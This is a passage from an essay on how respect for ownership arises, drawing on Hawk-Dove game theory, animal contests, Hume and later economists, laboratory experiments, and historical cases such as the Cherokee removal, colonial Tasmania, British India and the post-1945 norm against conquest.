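where S is how much stronger the intruder is, b is how much strength matters and a is the effect of residency. If a is zero, an intruder as strong as the owner wins half the time. Suppose instead that a is −1.4, that S is the intruder's advantage in weight as a percentage, and that b is 0.14. An intruder of equal weight then wins only 20% of the time. One that is 10% heavier has an even chance, and one that is 20% heavier wins 80% of the time. The residency effect in this example offsets a 10% difference in weight.

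Unlike asking whether owners usually win, this method separates the effect of residency from the tendency of stronger animals to become owners. But it doesn't show why residency helps. Owners might have a better position, or intruders might hold back. So Kokko and colleagues suggest drawing a second curve for willingness to fight. If a convention is at work, intruders that are stronger than the owner should be less willing to attack than their chance of winning would suggest. If residency only improves the owner's position, intruders should hold back only as much as their lower chance of winning would suggest.

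### Evidence for a convention

Animals without territories should be the least likely to respect an ownership convention, so they are a good test of its limits. Grafen's argument predicts that males shut out of a scarce and valuable resource will become desperados. *Surplus territory contenders in male red winged blackbirds* looks for desperados in a population that nested in ditches beside rural highways in southeastern Ontario. Owners were equally successful whatever the size of their harem, the number of their neighbours and whether they had probably fathered the young on the territory, which fits the idea that small differences in value stop mattering when the prize is vital. But the excluded males didn't escalate or fight to the death. Waiting for a vacancy may have given them better prospects than attacking, which is probably also why the webless spiders in Brazil stayed at the edge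 of the colony.

This kind of patience is compatible with an ownership convention but doesn't require one. An excluded blackbird that expects a vacancy has a reason to avoid any dangerous fight, whether or not its opponent is the owner.

Davies told Sridhar that he didn't think anybody now considered arbitrary asymmetries important. Kokko and colleagues reject that conclusion, because respect for ownership evolved in their model even without differences in strength. Evidence that owners are stronger, or value their territories more, therefore doesn't rule out an underlying convention. Kokko's group suggests that biologists may have to compare related species to work out whether the convention or the owners' advantage came first.

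Their argument is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the convention harder to test. If every real advantage is compatible with an underlying convention, finding one can't count against the convention, and finding none is only weak evidence for it, because researchers may have measured the wrong trait. Good evidence for a convention would be an intruder that wants the resource and could probably win it but still doesn't try.

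Most of the evidence falls short of that standard. Turner's retreating cichlids might meet it if we knew which of them wanted the territory and could have taken it. The tawny dragons and the crickets show that a weaker owner can defeat a stronger intruder, but those owners won by fighting. Great tits and speckled woods may fight harder for what they already hold, which would leave less for an ownership convention to explain.

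Kummer's baboon experiments come closest to showing that an ownership convention can restrain a stronger animal. One male in each pair was presumably at least slightly stronger, yet each held back when he arrived second. But reversing the males' roles doesn't measure how much stronger one of them was, so it can't show how large the difference could be before the convention failed.

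## Human property as a convention, and what law adds

People leave parked cars, unattended bicycles and empty houses alone, even when they could take them without a fight. But nearly everyone lives under laws that punish theft, so this restraint doesn't show that an ownership convention could last without law. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that the convention came first and that people added government later to make up for the convention's weaknesses.

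### Hume's account

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argued that people fight over possessions in particular because these are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and there are not enough of them for everyone. He contrasted possessions with peace of mind, which nobody can take from another person, and with health, which a thief gains nothing by damaging.

Hume thought people would eventually see that they did better by leaving each other's possessions alone, provided that others did the same. They wouldn't need to promise this, just as two men can row a boat together without a promise because each pulls his oar when the other does. Respect for possession grows slowly, as people repeatedly find out what happens when they break the rule.

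An intruder in the Hawk-Dove game holds back because the owner would fight, whereas Hume's reasoner holds back to preserve a useful practice. With V = 4 and C = 12, each party averages 2 per contest when everyone respects ownership and 4/3 when nobody does. A thief gains 4 at once by taking something from an owner who doesn't resist. If the theft destroyed the convention, the thief would lose an average of 2/3 in each later contest, so holding back would be better for the thief only if it expected more than six such contests.

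One theft might do that much damage in a village, but it would hardly matter in a large society. Hume wrote that when a society grows, people lose sight of their interest in keeping its rules, because the harm from each breach is distant and the gain is immediate. He used this to explain why large societies need government.

### Focal points and first possession

The economist Robert Sugden turned Hume's argument into game theory in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti explain in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (2020) that he kept the Hawk-Dove game but replaced offspring with utility and natural selection with learning. People try things, notice what works against the people they meet, and settle on a rule that nobody gains by breaking alone. Sugden's convention avoids the problem of large societies because it doesn't depend on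 anyone caring whether it survives, but it does need owners who will fight.

It also leaves open which rule people will settle on. Sugden's answer drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had examined in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate when they can't talk. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if nothing had been arranged. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A solution that people expect each other to pick is called a focal point.

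Focal points can work even when the parties want different things. In another of Schelling's problems, two people separately named heads or tails. If both said heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed. If they disagreed, neither got anything. Sixteen of 22 people in A's position said heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's. Most of the Bs accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to say heads. An intruder who leaves a thing to its owner is in a similar position, although it gets nothing.

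When two people want the same object, one of them usually already has it or got there first. Sugden thought people would notice this difference before others, such as height or who stood further north. It is also easy to check, and a person who has learned a rule based on it in one setting can apply the rule by analogy in another. Hume had made the similar point that the imagination readily connects a person with the thing he holds.

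A focal point may still leave details unclear. Hume retells a story about two groups of Greek colonists who each sent a messenger to claim an abandoned city. The messengers raced for it, and the slower one threw his spear into the gate before the other arrived. The groups then disagreed about who had got there first.

Communities can settle such questions with more detailed customs. In a 1989 article, Sugden described a fishing village in Yorkshire where the first person on a stretch of shore after high tide could collect the driftwood there. Two stones on top of a pile marked it as taken, and the claim lapsed if the pile was still there after two more high tides. The villagers had no written law on this, but their rule went beyond physical possession by protecting a pile after its owner had gone home.

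### Attachment to what one holds

Some economists think human respect for possession is not only learned. In *The evolution of private property*, Herbert Gintis (2007) begins with the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one has it. In experiments, people often ask about twice as much to give up an object as they would have paid for it. Gintis treats this as respect for property that works without a court to enforce it.

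His example, which Econlib quotes, is a pair of sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. The nest would be just as useful to another pair. If both pairs were equally strong and valued the nest equally, the second would have an even chance of winning it, and building nests would be pointless. Gintis argues that the builders value their own nest more and will therefore fight harder for it.

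Later authors disagree about whether his model produces this result. Fabbri and colleagues write that owners in the model put more effort into the contest than intruders do, while Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, write that both sides choose the same effort. Eswaran and Neary also report his separate argument that bourgeois populations earn more on average than anti-bourgeois ones and would therefore come to dominate when resources are scarce.

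Extra attachment helps make an owner's threat credible, but it may not be enough. In an evenly matched fight with C = 12, an owner gains by defending only if it values the thing at more than 12. If V is 4, an attachment that doubles it to 8 still leaves the owner better off giving way.

Eswaran and Neary built a model in which natural selection determines how attached people become to property. An owner works to produce something, for example by hunting a hare, and an intruder may then contest it. They divide the hare in proportion to the effort each puts into the contest, so an owner who puts in 3 units against the intruder's 2 keeps 60%.

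People in the model act on how much they feel the hare is worth, which can differ from what it adds to their survival. If owner and intruder valued it equally, they would split it equally, and the owner would have too little reason to hunt. Selection therefore makes people more attached to what they have produced. An intruder facing a determined owner does better by caring less, which widens the gap between their valuations.

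The difference is modest. When output is proportional to work and every owner meets an intruder, their equations give the owner's attachment as about 0.92 of the hare's real worth and the intruder's as about 0.65, and the owner keeps 54% of the hare. The basic model never gives the owner more than 56%, whatever the inputs. It explains why owners try harder, but its intruders still fight and leave with nearly half, while an intruder following the bourgeois convention leaves with nothing.

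First possession without labour makes the possessor more attached to a thing than an intruder is only if holding it makes it easier to defend. Otherwise, both end up equally attached. By the same reasoning, an intruder with the advantage in the contest would evolve the stronger attachment. The model also assumes that each side can see how much the other cares. Eswaran and Neary note that in other models, selection can't make a contestant value a thing at more or less than its real worth if opponents can't see how much the contestant cares.

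In a 2011 draft, Eswaran and Neary rejected convention as an explanation of human property because theft provokes an anger that breaking a mere convention probably would not. But in Sugden's theory, once people rely on a convention, a breach harms them, so they come to resent it and to disapprove of those who commit it. Both theories would therefore predict anger at theft.

### Experiments on ownership and strength

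Gintis also cites evidence on how far possession can protect a weaker party. In Sigg and Falett's baboon study, the researchers gave a low-ranking animal a can of food for five minutes while a dominant one watched, then let the dominant one in. Males never took the can from other males. Dominant males took it from females two-thirds of the time, and dominant females took it from lower-ranking females half the time. Among females, the holder usually kept the can when the two were one or two ranks apart and tended to lose it when they were three or more apart. This fits the idea that possession settles contests only up to a certain difference in strength, although rank also reflects things other than strength.

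Bakeman and Brownlee (1982), also cited by Gintis, recorded each attempt to take an object from another child among 11 toddlers and 13 preschoolers at a day care centre. There were about 12 attempts an hour among the toddlers and 5 among the preschoolers. In both groups, a taker was more likely to succeed if it was dominant or had been playing with the object in the previous minute, and the two factors mattered about equally. Toddlers' resistance depended mainly on dominance, while preschoolers' resistance depended more on whether the taker had just had the object, which suggests that the preschoolers had begun to recognise other children's claims.

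Adults can develop an ownership convention without an outside authority telling them to. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011), people controlled avatars in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight each other for it. When the food lay in patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no ownership convention appeared. That fits the theory, since a rule about who gets the food has little use when more lies nearby.

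Fabbri and colleagues tested possession against other cues. They had 474 people play a Hawk-Dove game for 30 rounds in groups of six, with a random opponent from the group each round. A player who fought while the other gave way won 50 tokens. Two fighters lost 25 each, and two players who gave way got 15 each. Without a convention, the equilibrium is to fight seven times in twelve. By these payoffs, that earns an average of 6.25 tokens a round, though the paper gives 7.5. If a convention settles who fights and who gives way, players average 25.

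Before each round in some groups, one of the two players received the tokens at random, found them in a treasure hunt or won them in a dull task of moving sliders on a screen. In other groups, the players got only a colour to tell them apart, either at random or through the treasure hunt.

Only one of the 15 groups with random colours clearly settled on a convention, although in theory any of these cues would work. The odds that an intruder would fight were about 1.9 times as high as in groups that worked for the tokens. Possession led players towards the bourgeois convention and never its reverse, and owners defended most when they had earned the tokens. An earned colour also worked, even though nobody held the tokens beforehand. A cue therefore seems to need some connection with deserving the prize.

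The players were equally strong, and most were university students who had grown up with property law and may have brought its rules with them. *Territory in the State of Nature* reports a laboratory test in which some players were better at appropriating resources than others. Equally strong players kept their ranges more separate than the paper's model predicted, while weaker players' ranges were engulfed by their opponents' more than predicted. Differences in strength seem to have mattered more than the model allowed.

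Some people show restraint even when the owner can't fight back. Fabbri and colleagues cite experiments in which people are free to take another person's money but still respect that person's holdings to some extent. The inequality for when an attack is worthwhile doesn't explain this. Those people must care about something besides the money, and a stronger agent might care only about what it can take.

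### Possession and title

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) argues in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights* that these theories explain possession rather than property. He defines possession as control of a thing, and property as a right that a public authority recognises and enforces. A thief possesses a stolen car but doesn't own it. On this view, property always involves at least three parties, because the state enforces the right between the other two. Hodgson accepts that norms of possession can arise without a state, as they have for most of human history, but he doesn't call them property.

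A homeowner with a registered title can borrow against the house, since the lender can claim it if the loan isn't repaid. Someone who only occupies a house can offer a lender much less security. Hodgson also argues that people obey the law partly because they think it legitimate, and that a theory of costs and benefits leaves this motive out. In a note to the same paper, Hodgson adds that laboratory conventions depend on reputation and trust within small groups, which work much less well in large societies.

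A convention that favours whoever holds a thing also stops protecting owners once they lose it. In Davies's experiment, the newcomer beat the original owner even after holding the sunspot only briefly. If people followed the same rule, they would treat a thief who got away with a car as its owner. With legal title, the original owner keeps the right to the car, and the police may help recover it.

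A convention theorist can accept all this and ask what makes the authority effective. Police officers obey their commanders and courts mostly because they expect other officers to do so. Hume observed in a later essay that the governed always have more force than those who govern them, so every government rests on opinion. So the state that enforces property may itself depend on a convention, though a far more complicated one than respect for whoever arrived first. Econlib adds that black markets exist even though the state refuses to enforce claims there and punishes the trade. Hodgson could reply that black-market traders have only possession. Even so, they hold and exchange things, so a state is not necessary for that.

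*Evolutionary Theory and the Origin of Property Rights* (2009) offers some support for treating the two stages separately. It argues that the usual economic account of how property rights develop, which goes back to Harold Demsetz, fails to explain the earliest ones. Those rights may have begun without a deliberate system, even if modern property needs one.

### What third-party enforcement changes

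Third-party enforcement is punishment of a taker by someone other than the victim. A simple extension of Maynard Smith and Parker's inequality shows the difference it makes. Suppose that others punish a taker with probability q, and that the punishment costs the taker S whether or not it won the fight. Attacking is then worth xV − (1 − x)C − qS, and leaving is worth 0. Respecting ownership pays when

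xV < (1 − x)C + qS.

Without the qS term, no value of C can deter an intruder that always wins. With it, such an intruder should hold back if V is less than qS. If V = 4 and S = 10, q must be more than 0.4 to deter the intruder.

| Intruder's chance of winning (x) | q needed if S = 5 | q needed if S = 10 | q needed if S = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | more than 0 | more than 0 | more than 0 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.16 | more than 0.08 | more than 0.02 |
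| 0.9 | more than 0.48 | more than 0.24 | more than 0.06 |
| 0.99 | more than 0.77 | more than 0.38 | more than 0.10 |
| 1 | more than 0.8 | more than 0.4 | more than 0.1 |

*V = 4 and C = 12 throughout.*

The required q rises only slightly between x = 0.99 and x = 1, because the punishment no longer depends on the owner winning. The damage k that a weak owner can do before it loses has a similar effect, but the owner has to inflict k itself, whereas others can impose S even after the owner has run away or died.

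Enforcers can deter taking more easily if they also return the thing when they punish the taker. An intruder that always wins then keeps the thing only with probability 1 − q, so it does better to respect ownership if (1 − q)V < qS. With V = 4 and S = 10, q has to be more than about 0.29, compared with 0.4 if the thing isn't returned. Legal title makes this possible by identifying who should get the thing back.

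The probability q depends on whether others find out that someone took the thing, identify the taker and then act. If they identify the taker 80% of the time and act in half of those cases, q is exactly 0.4, which isn't quite enough in the example. A taker that hides its identity can bring q close to zero, however severe the punishment is.

S also can't be more than the taker has to lose, so fines don't deter people with no money, and Grafen's desperados would be as hard for a court to deter as for an owner. When x = 1, S must be larger than V, since q can't exceed 1, so a punishment that protects a bicycle may not protect a country's whole wealth.

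S depends mainly on the enforcers' combined strength relative to the taker's. S is close to zero if they are too weak to hurt the taker, and q is close to zero if they are unwilling to.

### How weak parties act together

Suppose there are 100 enforcers, and each can reduce a taker's payoff by 0.2. None could deter the taker alone, but together they can raise S to 20. If V = 4, x = 1 and punishment is certain, more than 20 enforcers must take part to deter the taker. If the chance of punishment is only 50%, more than 40 must.

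Whether the weaker parties join in enforcement depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each one who joins gets a benefit of 1, such as pay. The taker's resistance causes a total loss of 30, divided equally among those who join. If all 100 join, each loses 0.3 and gains 1. If only ten join, each loses 3 and gains 1. People gain from joining only if more than 30 take part, so both full enforcement and no enforcement are stable. The weaker parties therefore need a convention of joining before they can uphold the ownership convention.

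A stronger taker makes enforcement harder. If its resistance would impose a total loss of 120 on the enforcers, each would lose 1.2 even if all of them joined. None would then have a reason to take part, even though together they might still be able to defeat the taker.

Law can help bring about full enforcement. It states in advance who owns what and what counts as taking, and everyone learns at once from a court's judgment whom to act against. Both can work as focal points even before anyone is punished. In 2005, McAdams and Nadler had people play a Hawk-Dove game in which a third party with no enforcement power named one of the two outcomes, and players moved towards it.

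Governments can also change the enforcers' payoffs. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the work will fail if he doesn't do his share, but that a thousand people can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others. A government solves this by giving a few officials a direct interest in getting the work done. Similarly, taxes pay the police, so nobody has to defend a neighbour's house out of generosity, and officials who refuse to act may lose their jobs.

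In *The Evolution of Property Rights*, Krier (2008) distinguishes cooperation, in which people work together for a shared purpose, from convergence. Respect for possession can arise by convergence, as each person separately learns that they do worse by attacking owners. Restraining someone stronger than any single enforcer requires cooperation, and a legal system is a standing arrangement for it.

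A taker that understands the arrangement can attack the enforcers' cooperation instead of the owner. It might threaten the enforcers one at a time, offer some of them a share of the prize, or persuade a court or legislature to name it as the owner. In the last case, the enforcers would be working for the taker, and expropriation would be legal. If the taker became stronger than all the enforcers combined, the formula would no longer protect anyone. Hume doubted that people would owe justice to creatures too weak to resist them. Some enforcers could be AI systems, but the same two conditions would apply to them.

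## Property between groups of very unequal strength

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist, however badly people provoked them. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that the creatures could own nothing. They would hold their possessions only by permission, and would have to hand over whatever people wanted.

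The argument follows from his view that justice exists only because it is useful. He tested that view by considering circumstances in which justice would be useless. Where everything is abundant, nobody needs to divide it up. After a shipwreck or in a besieged city, people may take what they need to survive. In war, the usual rules lapse between the two sides because neither gains by keeping them. Rules of property would be just as useless towards the powerless creatures, since the strong would lose nothing by breaking them. In the earlier inequalities, x is 1, the creatures can't inflict any k, and nobody punishes the taker, so the strong gain by taking whenever V is above zero.

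Hume describes creatures that are incapable of all resistance. This is a much more extreme inequality than is implied by "rough equality of power", which is how his premise is often summarised. Someone who would lose 99 fights in 100 but could injure the winner isn't in the position he describes. Hume thought that animals were, and he added that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine" the same of them. The wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken. He also thought that men, when united, were strong enough to keep women from owning anything, but that women could usually break up the alliance.

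One reply to Hume is that property would be extremely useful to the weak creatures. He can call it useless only by excluding them from the public whose interest counts, and he excludes them because they are weak. John Rawls kept a version of Hume's premise in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), listing roughly similar powers among the conditions that make justice necessary. Brian Barry objected that a theory of justice based on mutual advantage abandons the people who most need protection, and Martha Nussbaum made a similar objection on behalf of disabled people and animals. David Gauthier, who did base morality on mutual advantage, accepted that it leaves out those who have nothing to offer or withhold.

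Barry and Nussbaum may well be right about what the strong owe the weak, but Hume also predicted that the strong will take what they like unless compassion stops them, and moral objections don't refute that prediction. It is incomplete, though, because "the strong" are usually many people who need things from each other. In Hume's own example, men lose their power over women when their alliance breaks up. He also thought that the boundaries of justice widen when separate societies find it convenient to deal with one another, so a weak group with something to trade might be better off than the weak creatures he imagined.

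### Claims in the California gold rush

The economist John Umbeck thought that force determines who owns what even among equals, and he tested the idea on the California gold rush. In February 1848, less than three weeks after the first discovery, the American military governor abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. The miners were trespassers on federal land until 1866. The United States was far stronger than any group of miners, but its garrison in California fell from about 1,059 men in 1847 to about 660 in 1848, partly because soldiers earning $7 a month deserted to dig for gold.

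Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, found no agreements from 1848 that gave a miner exclusive rights to a plot, since anyone who felt crowded could move upstream. Nearly 40,000 people arrived by sea in 1849, and miners then began to hold meetings to set the size of claims. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of the resulting agreements, all settled by majority vote. He reasoned that almost everyone carried a gun, and that if miners were about equally good at shooting, the larger group would win a fight, so a vote gave the same result without one.

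He found one place where the claim holders were outnumbered. The first miners on a river bar had staked out large claims, and a crowd of newcomers voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The holders had to submit, but the miners then chose their new plots in order of arrival, so the newcomers reduced the size of the claims without ending the priority of those who came first.

Umbeck took the argument further in *Might Makes Rights* (1981). According to the historian Andrea McDowell's summary of his later work, in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012), he held that miners could spend their time either digging or fighting for more land, and that the rules gave each man what he would have won by fighting. McDowell reports Richard Zerbe and Leigh Anderson's objection that Americans hardly ever fought each other over claims. This isn't decisive, because in Umbeck's theory,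 miners avoid fights by foreseeing how they would end. McDowell's own objections are harder to answer. A man who fights risks being shot as well as losing working hours, so the trade-off between digging and fighting doesn't work as Umbeck describes. And without the threat of fighting, his theory can't predict which of many workable systems of property the miners would choose.

The miners' claims were not very secure either. Clay and Wright (2011) report in *Gold Rush Legacy* that claim jumping, which meant taking over a claim whose holder had broken the rules, became the most common way of acquiring one. According to *Order Without Law?*, the mining codes dealt with the rights of jumpers as much as those of holders, which led to constant litigation. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, by contrast, describes the system as stable because miners could expect other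 holders to defend their rights, as Sugden's theory requires.

The gold rush mostly provides evidence about ownership between near-equals. People outside the miners' meetings did much worse. McDowell notes that American miners used force to expel other ethnic groups, and in 1850 the state began charging foreign miners $20 a month, almost three times a soldier's pay. Native Californians, who had lived on the land first, did not share the miners' equal vote. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that their population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, through disease, hunger and killing.

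### The Cherokee

The Cherokee had a claim to their land that the stronger side's own law recognised, which most weaker parties lack. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed them the land they had not given up. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and many of them farmed much as their white neighbours did. But Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there. It extended its laws over Cherokee territory, barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in its courts, and gave their land to its own citizens by lottery.

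In 1831 Georgia imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia kept him in prison until January 1833. President Andrew Jackson, who had signed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, wrote to a friend that the decision was stillborn and that the Court could not make Georgia obey.

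In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away all the nation's land in the east for $5 million and land beyond the Mississippi. The principal chief, John Ross, and most of the nation rejected the treaty, but the Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers rounded up those who had stayed. About 16,000 people went west in that removal and the years just before it. The usual estimate is that 4,000 died, but the demographer Russell Thornton has argued that the evidence for this figure is thin and that 8,000 would not be unreasonable.

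The two sides shared a legal system well enough for the Cherokee to hire a former attorney general and win. The Court's ruling made it clear who the owner was, but q in the inequality for third-party enforcement stayed close to zero because the officials who could have enforced the ruling favoured the taker. The government also made the taking legal by finding some Cherokees who would sign a treaty.

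The Cherokee had once been more useful to their neighbours, supplying deerskins and, in 1814, fighting beside Jackson against the Creeks at Horseshoe Bend. By the 1830s the deer trade had collapsed and the United States had no rival in the region for the Cherokee to side with. Georgia's planters wanted the land and already held enslaved people to work it.

Still, the law gave the Cherokee allies in Congress and probably delayed their expulsion by several years. About a thousand remained in North Carolina, and some of them kept their homes because a white trader, William Holland Thomas, held the land for them in his own name.

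### Tasmania

Britain founded a settlement in Tasmania in 1803 and made no treaty with the Aboriginal people there. Historians' estimates of the Aboriginal population at that time range from about 3,000 to well over 6,000. The violence was worst after the early 1820s, when colonists with large flocks of sheep spread across the best hunting grounds. In the war that followed, Aboriginal bands killed more than 200 colonists, and the historian Nicholas Clements estimates that colonists killed at least 600 Aboriginal people.

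In 1828 Tasmania's governor, George Arthur, declared martial law. Two years later he sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts, hoping to drive the Aboriginal bands onto a peninsula. The operation captured two people. Arthur had more success through George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, and only 47 of that group were still alive by 1847. Aboriginal communities descended from other families survive in Tasmania today.

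Officials regarded Aboriginal people as British subjects, which should have given them legal protection. But the courts didn't accept their evidence, because they couldn't swear a Christian oath, and the colony didn't recognise their title to land. The graziers had convict workers, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. The government in London disliked settlers killing Aboriginal people, but a letter to London and its reply took most of a year, and colonial courts hardly ever tried a settler for it.

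This case is awkward for Hume's premise, because the Tasmanians could make the colonists feel the effects of their resentment and still won no property. Hume argued that the strong have no reason to respect people who can't resist, but it doesn't follow that they will respect people who can. The inequality for the harm the loser can inflict has the same limitation, because a much stronger intruder may be able to accept heavy losses once, remove the owner and so end the resistance. Arthur later told London that it had been a fatal error not to make a treaty at the start, which suggests he thought the colony, too, had suffered more than it needed to.

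### Indian landlords and princes

Many titles survived under British rule in India. The East India Company gained control of Bengal's revenue in 1765, and its Permanent Settlement of 1793 made the zamindars, who had collected land revenue under the Mughals, proprietors of their estates in return for a fixed yearly payment. If a zamindar failed to pay by sunset on the due date, the Company could auction the estate. Between 1794 and 1807 it sold estates that owed about two fifths of the revenue of Bengal and Bihar, most of them to Indian buyers. Title became more secure as an institution, but many zamindars lost theirs. The settlement did little to protect the customary rights of the peasants who worked the land.

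The princes' position was less secure at first. Under Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, the Company annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir, including Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur. In 1856 it annexed Awadh on the ground that its king governed badly. Many landlords in Awadh joined the great revolt of 1857. The British put it down but changed their policy. Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858 promised that Britain would seek no more territory in India and would respect the rights of the princes. The government gave most of the Awadh landlords their estates back if they submitted, and in 1881 it returned Mysore to its royal family after fifty years of direct rule. When the British left in 1947, more than 550 princely states covered about two fifths of the subcontinent.

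The British showed this restraint largely because princes and landlords were useful to them. As a tiny minority in India, the British needed others to collect taxes, keep order and supply troops. Princes and landlords did this cheaply, and most of the princes had stayed loyal in the 1857 rebellion. Some people on the stronger side were also willing to hold those who took property to account. In 1788 Parliament began the impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, on charges that included extorting money from the raja of Benares and seizing treasure from the royal women of Awadh. The Lords acquitted him in 1795, but only after a seven-year trial.

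The two sides shared a legal system only in part. Company courts heard disputes over estates, but the British themselves interpreted their treaties with the princes. The people who kept their holdings were those the British had chosen to rule through, so the survival of princely title is poor evidence that title protects a conquered population. After the British left, India absorbed the princely states on its territory within a few years, its state governments abolished the zamindars' estates in the 1950s, and in 1971 it ended the payments it had promised the princes.

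The three conquests suggest that being useful to the stronger side protected people better than having a good legal case. The Cherokee lost nearly everything even though they had the best case.

### The rule against conquest

Since 1945 many weak states have kept territory that a stronger neighbour could have taken. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against any state's territory, and political scientists call the wider expectation the territorial integrity norm. Mark Zacher published the best-known figures in 2001. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich 2025) reproduces his counts, and the last column adds percentages.

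| Period | Territorial conflicts between states | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Tanisha Fazal's article *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) credits a norm for the sudden drop in conquest after the Second World War. Hensel and Frederick, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, also find that as the norm strengthened, states made fewer new claims and settled fewer of the existing ones by conquest.

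In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) compiled a more complete list of conquest attempts and came to doubt this explanation. Attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a state would often start a war and then occupy a large area. Now it is more likely to seize a small one, often with few people and no garrison, and hope that the victim won't think it worth a war. Altman concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war, but object much less to taking territory as such. This is closer to the Hawk-Dove game than to a moral rule, because the intruder respects ownership where the owner would fight and takes what nobody is guarding.

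His later book, *Taking Territory*, extends the count to 2024 and includes the invasion of Ukraine. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), it covers 175 attempts at conquest since 1918 and finds the same pattern, with large conquests in decline and small seizures persisting. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion an outlier because it was an attempt to capture an entire country. One such attempt doesn't reverse the trend, though the trend also reflects how other states responded to earlier attempts.

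The main enforcer was the United States. In *Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law* (Columbia Law School), Hakimi points to American action to preserve the territory of states outside American alliances, such as Kuwait in 1990 and 1991 and, more recently, Ukraine. Iraq was much stronger than Kuwait, but a coalition much stronger than Iraq drove it out. Russia has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, so other states have mostly limited themselves to sanctions and to arming Ukraine. In the earlier notation, they have raised C and k because they couldn't safely impose a large enough S.

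The United States conquered Iraq in 2003, when no state could have done the same to the United States. It did not annex Iraq, and Goettlich argues that a narrow rule against annexation helped it to present the invasion as legitimate. A very strong state may keep to such a rule because it can get most of what it wants without owning the land, so V is small and the rule is hardly tested. Goettlich also notes that the American president has since threatened to take over Canada, Greenland, Gaza and the Panama Canal. If the strongest enforcer stops upholding the rule, weak states will need some other source of q and S.

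Goettlich's main finding is that European states never conquered territory from each other's established colonies between 1815 and 1914. By one count, none of the 18 wars between European powers in that period was fought over colonies, compared with 4 of 29 in the century before. Over the same period, these states subjugated people across Africa and Asia. They regarded international law as applying to "civilised" nations, and John Stuart Mill wrote that nothing done to a barbarous people could violate it. A convention can therefore hold among strong parties for a century and give no protection to weaker ones outside it. Weak states did better after 1945 partly because the rule against conquest now covered them, and former colonies became members of the United Nations.

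### Wars over who was there first

In *Grounds for War* (*International Security*, 2013–14), Dominic Johnson and Monica Duffy Toft used the theory of animal contests to explain territorial wars. They argued that people, like many animals, have evolved to defend territory they already hold, and that residents will accept heavy losses to keep it, even when the land seems hardly worth fighting for. An intruder that considers only the two sides' strength will therefore underestimate them. On their account, war is especially likely when both sides think of themselves as the resident, as Serbs and Albanians did in Kosovo. Gilbert's two swallowtails were likewise both residents of the same hilltop.

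The theory may help to explain why residents fight, but it doesn't show that fighting saves them. The Tasmanians were residents and resisted so strongly that the governor called out much of the colony against them, but they were still conquered. Long residence didn't stop the Cherokee's neighbours from raffling off Cherokee farms. A resident's advantage can decide a fairly even contest, but these two conquests were far from even. It is also unclear how much evolved attachment to land contributes to wars between states, since governments have strategic and domestic reasons for refusing to give up territory.

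### How much the cases can show

The three conquests are not a random sample. The Cherokee and Tasmanian cases are famous because the losses were so severe, and the Indian case is included because some titles survived. There is no full list of encounters between strong and weak groups and their outcomes, so we can't work out how often property survived. Such a list would have to include cases in which the strong group never tried to take anything, and these leave few records. Counts of interstate conflicts are more systematic, but they include only recorded disputes between recognised states, so they omit the collapse of Native property in California.

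The cases can still refute general claims. Worcester's victory in court shows that a clear legal title isn't enough to protect a weaker group's property, and Tasmania shows that the ability to hurt the taker isn't enough either. India after 1858 shows that a conqueror may leave large holdings alone for ninety years. The cases can't show how likely any of these outcomes is, or which of several causes produced it, because usefulness, numbers and outside support changed together.

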